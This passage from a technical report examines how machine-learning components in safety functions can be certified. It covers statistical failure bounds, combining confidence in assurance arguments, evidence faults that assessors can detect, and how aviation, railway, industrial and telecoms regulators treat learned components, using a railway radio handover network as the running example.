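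The team estimated the failure rate by varying the distance and angle of the approach, using an algorithm that concentrates simulated tests near the boundary between success and failure. After 33 rounds, the estimate was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. The team had stopped early on purpose to show what an applicant could do after a bad result, so the figure is not a final assessment of the detector. One suggestion was to activate the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. This remedy is sound if software enforces the restriction and new data confirm the lower rate.

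The real test data are limited for such a strict target: 3,488 images from nine flights, and images from one landing are far from independent. By the zero-failure rule, nine flights without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 28 per cent per flight. The claim of 1 in 10,000 would therefore depend almost entirely on the simulator. Durand and colleagues recognise that flight tests must validate the simulator, and suggest flying at the points where the algorithm located the failure boundary.

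Their control of the data is the part most worth copying. A certification team receives each batch of recordings first, holds some back and runs the finished model on those itself. Images from one landing never appear in both the training and test sets. If the model fails, the developers learn the general features of the failures but do not receive the images. The developers may train the model on images from all the airports the aircraft will use, just as a railway can train its model on the line named in the claim.

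### Why confidence cannot simply be multiplied

An assessor may want a single number for the whole case. Suppose she is 90, 85 and 80 per cent sure of three claims that support a fourth. Multiplying gives 61 per cent, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show that the right answer depends on how the three claims support the fourth:

| Relationship between the claims | Calculation | Result |
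|---|---|---|
| All must hold; any dependence between them is possible | 100 per cent minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, independently | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important set of conditions | Average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns, and the weaker ones add nothing | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each is independent support for the same conclusion | 100 per cent minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

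Confidences can be multiplied along a chain in which every step has to work. The monitor must detect a bad handover, the switch must respond to the monitor, and the fallback must then restore the link. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar chain from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), about taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The confidences were 48 per cent for detecting the attack, 81 per cent for revising the safety case and 56 per cent for taking the system offline, which multiply to 22 per cent. Multiplying them is valid because each later figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

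Multiplying confidence values gives the wrong result when two kinds of evidence support the same claim. A successful field test and a relevant proof should together give more confidence than either alone, but the product of their confidence values is lower than both. Leaving out claims also raises the result. Twenty claims at 99 per cent each give 82 per cent, and deleting ten of them would raise this to 90 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby used multiplication in their earlier work but no longer recommend it for general use.

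The higher results in the table need justification too. If two sources each give 49 per cent confidence, their combined confidence is 74 per cent if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent if they are not. A simulator and a field test, for example, share errors if engineers built the simulator from recordings made on the train used in the field test.

Averages can hide a weak claim. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published ways of calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. In some, 19 strong claims outweighed a very weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that, before calculating anything, an assessor should reject a case that contains a claim she does not believe. If she accepts every claim, she can use the numbers to compare designs or find where more evidence would be most useful, but not to decide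 whether the argument is sound.

A more practical calculation asks how bad the system could be if the case is wrong. Bloomfield (2024) gives the formula

expected failure rate = c × target + (1 − c) × worst rate,

where c is the assessor's confidence that the system meets its target. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that the handover network meets 1 in 10,000, but thinks it could otherwise fail in 1 of 100 handovers. The expected rate is then 0.0006, six times the target. Raising her confidence to 99 per cent would reduce it to 0.0002. If the monitor and fallback could instead limit the worst rate to 1 in 1,000, it would fall to about 0.00015 with no increase in confidence.

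### Common faults

Most of these faults leave traces in dates, counts and version numbers, which an assessor can check without understanding the network:

| Fault | What it does to the evidence | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The team reuses test data for tuning | Developers adapt the model to the test, so the bound no longer holds | The log contains several test runs or versions; results worsen on fresh recordings |
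| The team excludes failures as outliers | The failure count is too low | The report contains fewer handovers than the train's own counter; the exclusion rule is newer than the failure |
| The team narrows the operating conditions after the test | The remaining data look good because the failures determined what to remove | The limits in the claim closely match the places or times of the failures |
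| The team quotes a bound without its assumptions | Readers apply the bound to conditions it does not cover | The case says "99.99 per cent reliable" without a unit, version, confidence level or operating conditions |

Developers can reuse test data without copying it into the training set. If they see the score, adjust the model and request another test, they gradually fit the model to the test data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) allows several models to be evaluated on the test data, but only under careful control, because uncontrolled evaluation can invalidate the performance guarantees. In the runway case, the general descriptions of failures also give developers some information about the test data, so the team would need fresh test data after several rounds.

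If a team excludes a failure because it blames a loose cable, the assessor should ask whether the team also excluded successful handovers made with loose cables.

Narrowing the operating conditions can also make the bound look better than it is. Two failures in 30,000 handovers support a bound of 1 in 4,800. If the team divides the line into 100 equally busy sections and excludes the two where the failures happened, about 29,400 handovers without a failure remain, which seem to support a bound of 1 in 9,800. Excluding those sections would improve the bound even if the failures were scattered purely by chance, so the improvement may give the assessor no information about the remaining sections.

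### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that asking them to show that the system is safe encourages them to collect evidence for what they already believe. She preferred that analysts try to show that it is unsafe.

The best-known evidence is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying. This shows that an assurance case can fail in the way Leveson describes, but a team with the same assumption could have filled in a checklist just as carelessly, so the loss is not evidence that assurance cases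 are worse than other methods.

Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that the search for defeaters makes teams argue against themselves. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) goes further by describing counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite of a claim. This answers Leveson's objection in principle, but there is little evidence yet that it changes what teams find. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves write that the explicit use of defeaters is new and needs further evaluation. A team under pressure can also list only weak doubts and refute them all. For the handover network, the railway could reduce that risk by appointing a reviewer who did not help build it, giving them the raw test records, and barring the team from closing the reviewer's doubts on its own.

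## What certifying bodies accept and what they dispute

Each certifying body judges an assurance case by its own sector's rules, which differ widely in how much weight they give a statistical bound. Europe's aviation regulator asks for one. Railway and industrial standards use measured failure rates for hardware and availability, but for software they base the assessment mainly on how it was developed. Telecoms regulators mostly ask for neither statistical evidence nor evidence of how the software was developed.

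### Aviation's request for a bound

Aviation software has a development assurance level (DAL). At level A a failure could destroy the aircraft, and at level D the effect is minor. Ground systems have similar scales, called SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the strictest.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out what it expects of machine learning in Issue 02 of a concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper is not law, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. One objective, LM-04, is to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. It has the form

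P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the chance that the data were misleading. EASA gives a classical formula for the gap:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns this kind of network could fit. If d is 1,000 for the handover network, then with 30,000 training handovers and δ = 5 per cent, the formula allows a gap of up to 37 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points, the entire failure target, would take about 2.2 trillion handovers, or some 200,000 years of traffic from the fleet of 100 trains.

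EASA concedes that bounds based on a network's complexity are often far too loose for large networks. For now, it accepts bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on complexity, provided the applicant has a large separate test set. The Clopper–Pearson bound is one of these, so a result such as 2 failures in 77,500 handovers is the kind of evidence EASA has in mind.

Another objective, LM-14, requires the applicant to verify the anticipated bound on the test data. This check would be circular if the team computed the bound from the same data, so the team would do better to predict the bound from earlier recordings and keep a fresh set for LM-14.

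The applicant also chooses the acceptable levels for most metrics and has little guidance on demonstrating them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

### Limits on criticality and autonomy

For supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept components up to DAL C, or SWAL 3 and AL 4 for ground systems. For unsupervised learning, the limit is one level lower. EASA set these limits because it has little experience with the guidance and because methods for the hardest objectives are not ready.

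The DAL C limit is also close to the point where testing becomes impractical. DAL C covers "major" failures, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A large fleet can collect enough failure-free hours to support that figure, but the next level up would require 100 times as many hours.

Issue 02 also rules out learning in service, so a retrained handover network would need a controlled update. It is less clear whether EASA would object to an online conformal margin, which does not change the weights but keeps adjusting a number that affects the output. A team planning to use one should ask EASA early.

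Issue 02 also would not cover a learned handover controller on an aircraft's data link, because the controller would act alone and Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. If engineers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, its training method would fall outside Issue 02 as well. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds both advanced automation and reinforcement learning.

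According to an unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 03 would also let a system with a proven net safety benefit drop one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 does not allow this. If the final text keeps the provision, a learned component shown to prevent accidents could need less evidence that it does not cause them.

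### From the concept paper to binding rules

In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal deliberately limits criticality at first and bars continuous learning in safety-related systems (*Navigating the Runway*). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to issue its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

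A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said it was due in 2026, but as of September it had not appeared. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* base the whole task on Issue 02, so the request for bounds may well carry over into the final guidance, though for now the request has no legal force.

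The same terms of reference list two regulations on ground equipment for amendment. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) explains that Regulation 2023/1768 governs the certification and declaration of equipment for air traffic management, and Regulation 2023/1769 governs the approval of organisations that design or make it. Equipment that carries speech or data between controllers and pilots needs a certificate from EASA. An approved organisation can itself declare compliance for equipment that links ground stations. A learned receiver would go through the same procedures as a conventional one. Until EASA amends the regulations, the applicant and EASA have to agree on the extra evidence case by case.

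### The industry standard for aviation

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the detailed development process, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that covers only supervised models that do not change in service. The draft covers components up to DAL C, and up to SWAL 2 or AL 3 on the ground. Its ground limit is one level more critical than EASA's, so a ground component could fully comply with the standard and still be too critical for EASA to accept.

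The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027. An applicant can therefore use the draft for planning but cannot yet claim compliance with a published standard.

### Railways

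The EN 50126 standards cover reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. For safety, engineers derive a tolerable failure rate for each function and convert it into a safety integrity level (SIL). EN 50716, which replaced the older software standards EN 50128 and EN 50657 in 2023, then prescribes development and testing techniques for software at each SIL. Developers do not have to show that the software achieves the tolerable rate, because the standards treat software faults as design errors and do not assign them a probability.

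The railway software standards have no obvious place for trained weights. EN 50128 marked AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SILs 1 to 4. EN 50716 offers no set of techniques that would justify a neural network at a given SIL, so an applicant would have to persuade an independent assessor that some alternative was equivalent.

Statistical evidence is easier to get accepted for availability. A railway can treat the handover network's target of at most 0.002 interruptions per train-hour as an availability requirement and demonstrate it with a field trial, provided the safety layer makes the radio a black channel. The standards then allow a statistical bound for the network, but the bound does not count when the software behind the safety function is graded.

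EN 50126 also recognises three ways to justify a risk: following a code of practice, comparing the system with an accepted reference system, and estimating the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for learned handovers, but the old handwritten rule could serve as the reference. The team would have to show that the network loses the link no more often than the rule does on the same line. Shadow mode and a limited live trial could help show this.

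### Industrial safety functions

IEC 61508 mentions AI in one entry of its software tables, which covers only AI used for fault correction. The entry makes no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1 and lists it as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, which means that a developer who uses the technique has to justify it. The entry is therefore not a ban on neural networks, although people often cite it as one.

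An informative annex in Part 7 of the standard explains how to judge existing software by its record, using the zero-failure rule. For SIL 4, it calls for 300 million hours without a failure at 95 per cent confidence, or 460 million at 99 per cent. The test inputs must also have the same distribution as the inputs in service, the runs must be independent, and the tester must be able to detect every failure. The annex predates modern neural networks, but its arithmetic does not depend on how the software was developed.

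ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods that are already available, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III. The report separately grades how the AI is used, from level A, where it is part of a safety function, to level D, where separation and other controls prevent it from affecting one. The handover network would probably be at level C, which covers indirect effects on a safety function, because its failures make the safety layer stop trains more often.

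TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification that should turn the report's ideas into requirements, with guidance and examples. Neither document replaces the SIL targets in IEC 61508.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning. A supplier of a frozen network might argue that its component no longer evolves, but it should settle whether that argument holds before choosing an assessment route.

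### Telecoms and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. Whether a learned controller counts depends on whether one follows the Act's definition of a safety component or one of its recitals. The definition, adopted in 2024, includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, which would fit a scheduler that could block emergency calls. The recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it or the public but are not needed for it to function, which would exclude a scheduler because a network cannot function without one. An AI monitor that looks for blocked emergency calls fits both descriptions.

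The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and declare their accuracy, but it lets the provider set the values. For critical infrastructure, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for this category to 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products, the corresponding date is 2 August 2028. Suppliers should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on either date. Railways and aviation are treated separately, with the Act's requirements applied through each sector's own rules.

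*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that the United States had no binding federal AI law as of early 2026. The Federal Communications Commission authorises radio equipment mainly to control interference and human exposure to radio waves. It also requires providers of emergency-call services to certify each year that they have taken measures such as backup power and separate circuits. These rules apply whether or not a network uses AI, and they do not require a failure rate.

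The UK likewise relies on its existing regulators. Network operators must take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available. In 2024 the regulator Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million after a 2023 fault blocked nearly 14,000 emergency call attempts. The same duty would apply if a learned component caused such a failure, but nobody would have checked the component's failure rate beforehand.

The sectors compare as follows:

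| Rules | Numerical bound | Highest level for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Requested; applicant proposes the value | DAL C; SWAL 3 or AL 4 on the ground |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Allowed, as a performance threshold | DAL C; SWAL 2 or AL 3 on the ground |
| EN 50126 and EN 50716 | Allowed for availability, ignored for software integrity | No established route at SIL 1 to 4 |
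| IEC 61508 | Allowed for software with a long record | No general limit; AI fault correction not recommended from SIL 2 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Allowed | No limit set |
| EU AI Act | Threshold required; provider sets the value | No graded levels |
| US and UK telecoms rules | Ignored | No graded levels |

### The pilots' case against black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, comes closest to opposing any learned components in safety functions. It accepts AI that supports analysis, but told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems nobody can understand or trace are "unsuitable" for safety-critical use.

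The association raises two concerns that a low average failure rate does not resolve. Its best argument is that investigators may learn which input caused a neural network to fail without learning which other inputs would. When they find a faulty line of code, they can correct it and search other aircraft for the same fault. The association also warns that an AI system may produce a made-up answer outside its intended conditions without alerting the user.

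The argument is weaker for radio links than for cockpits. No person can decide a handover that must finish within 300 milliseconds, so human authority is not an alternative. Railways already send safety messages over public networks whose software they cannot inspect. A ban could also prevent safety improvements. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that some AI applications improve safety in ways conventional methods cannot.

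### The case for accepting a bound

Levy and Perl want regulators to treat AI more like aircraft systems, which have explicit failure targets. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show, with a statistical test, that the system's failure rate is below that limit.

Testing a network against a failure limit set by a public body is attractive because it separates two decisions that developers now tend to make together. The public body decides how many failures society should accept, and testers measure whether the network meets that limit. Anyone can repeat the test against the same limit, and the supplier does not have to reveal the network's weights.

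Levy and Perl propose an existing tool called RoMA for the measurement. It makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its most plausible wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one type and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

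On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. That is encouraging, but if "1 per cent" means one percentage point, an error of that size would be 100 times the handover network's entire failure target. Using Hoeffding's inequality for that target would also require about 150 million samples. RoMA measures whether small disturbances change a decision, not whether the train keeps its link. The two-stage procedure would work better here with a direct count of failed handovers.

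### The case for certifying what surrounds the network

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center argue in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that statistical testing alone is insufficient because no finite test set can establish correctness for every input. They work on collision avoidance, where the correct advice for each situation is already known and stored in a table. One version of this table would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes.

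Their solution is to train a small neural network to reproduce the table, run it on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, conventional software checks the small table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed. The best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than 10 times smaller for vertical ones.

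This design's strength is that safety no longer depends on the quality of the network, since a bad network just needs a larger table. However, the guarantee covers only the points on the table's grid, and real aircraft also fly between them. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a reduced problem.

The handover network has no such table of correct answers. Even if it had one, a network that got 3 per cent of its 10²¹ inputs wrong would need a correction table with 3 × 10¹⁹ entries. The team can still certify a monitor and a handwritten fallback, but must then estimate statistically how many bad handovers the monitor misses, which Christensen and colleagues avoid having to do.

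### The case for a disciplined process

The committee behind ED-324 relies mainly on controlled development. Its presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Because a frozen network is deterministic, a wrong answer counts as a development error. On this view, the remedy is to control the requirements, data, training and verification, and to limit the damage from any remaining errors by keeping the component out of the most critical functions.

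Aviation's experience supports this. Levy and Perl, who favour a statistical test, report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. But that record depends on whether one counts crashes caused by wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements specified. Checking software against requirements offers less protection when nobody can write the requirements out in full, as with a neural network.

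The committee relies on more than process, since the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Accepting some errors requires estimating how often they occur, so the committee is closer to Levy and Perl than the language of correct and incorrect software suggests.

### Whether test data represent service

Levy and Perl acknowledge that statistical verification depends on how the tester samples inputs, so the reliability of their certificate depends on that sampling too. EASA tries to make the sampling checkable. It asks for data drawn independently and from the right distribution, and suggests standard statistical tests to compare features such as altitude or time of day. Applicants should choose the tests in advance, to avoid picking ones that give the result they want.

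Such comparisons can miss important gaps. Suppose 10 per cent of handovers happen in tunnels and 10 per cent in heavy traffic, both in the test and in service. The test figures match the service figures even if the test contains no tunnel handovers in heavy traffic. EASA closes this gap by asking for coverage of every pair of operating parameters. Ten parameters divided into four ranges each give 720 combinations, which is practical. Covering every group of three would take 7,680, and covering all ten together would take about a million.

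Supporters of bounds can reply that most of those combinations do not matter. The pilots' association and Christensen's team have reason to doubt that anyone knows in advance which ones matter. The disagreement is smallest for a fixed railway line, where trains pass the same stations every day, and largest for public networks, where phones, traffic and surroundings keep changing.

### Whether anyone can estimate rare failures

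A team can check a target of 1 failure in 10,000 handovers by counting failures directly. Stricter targets require extrapolation, and the result can depend on the choice of curve. Suppose a RoMA analysis shows that a wrong answer needs a score 3.72 standard deviations above the average. Under a bell curve, a score that high occurs once in 10,000 times. Under a curve with slightly heavier tails, such as Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, it occurs about once in 1,000 times. With a few hundred samples, a goodness-of-fit test would often fail to distinguish the two curves.

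This supports the limits that EASA and the ED-324 committee have set. It is also the basis of Christensen and colleagues' strongest argument, because an exhaustive check needs no extrapolation. But a designer can use that check only where the correct answers are known and few enough to go through. For other components, the designer must either set a moderate target that tests can demonstrate or design the system so that something else prevents the rare accident.

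### Whether a good process predicts a failure rate

Following the process for DAL C does not show that a component fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to relying on process evidence for very low failure rates applies here too. Assurance levels look like failure rates because the system analysis links each level to the severity of a failure, and each severity to a permitted probability.

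Process evidence could still shorten the test by supplying the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference, if someone could justify that belief. One way to justify it would be to compare how often components fail in service. If the process predicts failure rates, components developed to DAL C should fail less often than those developed to DAL D. Too few learned components have been approved for that comparison, and ED-324 would have to be in use for years before the data became available.
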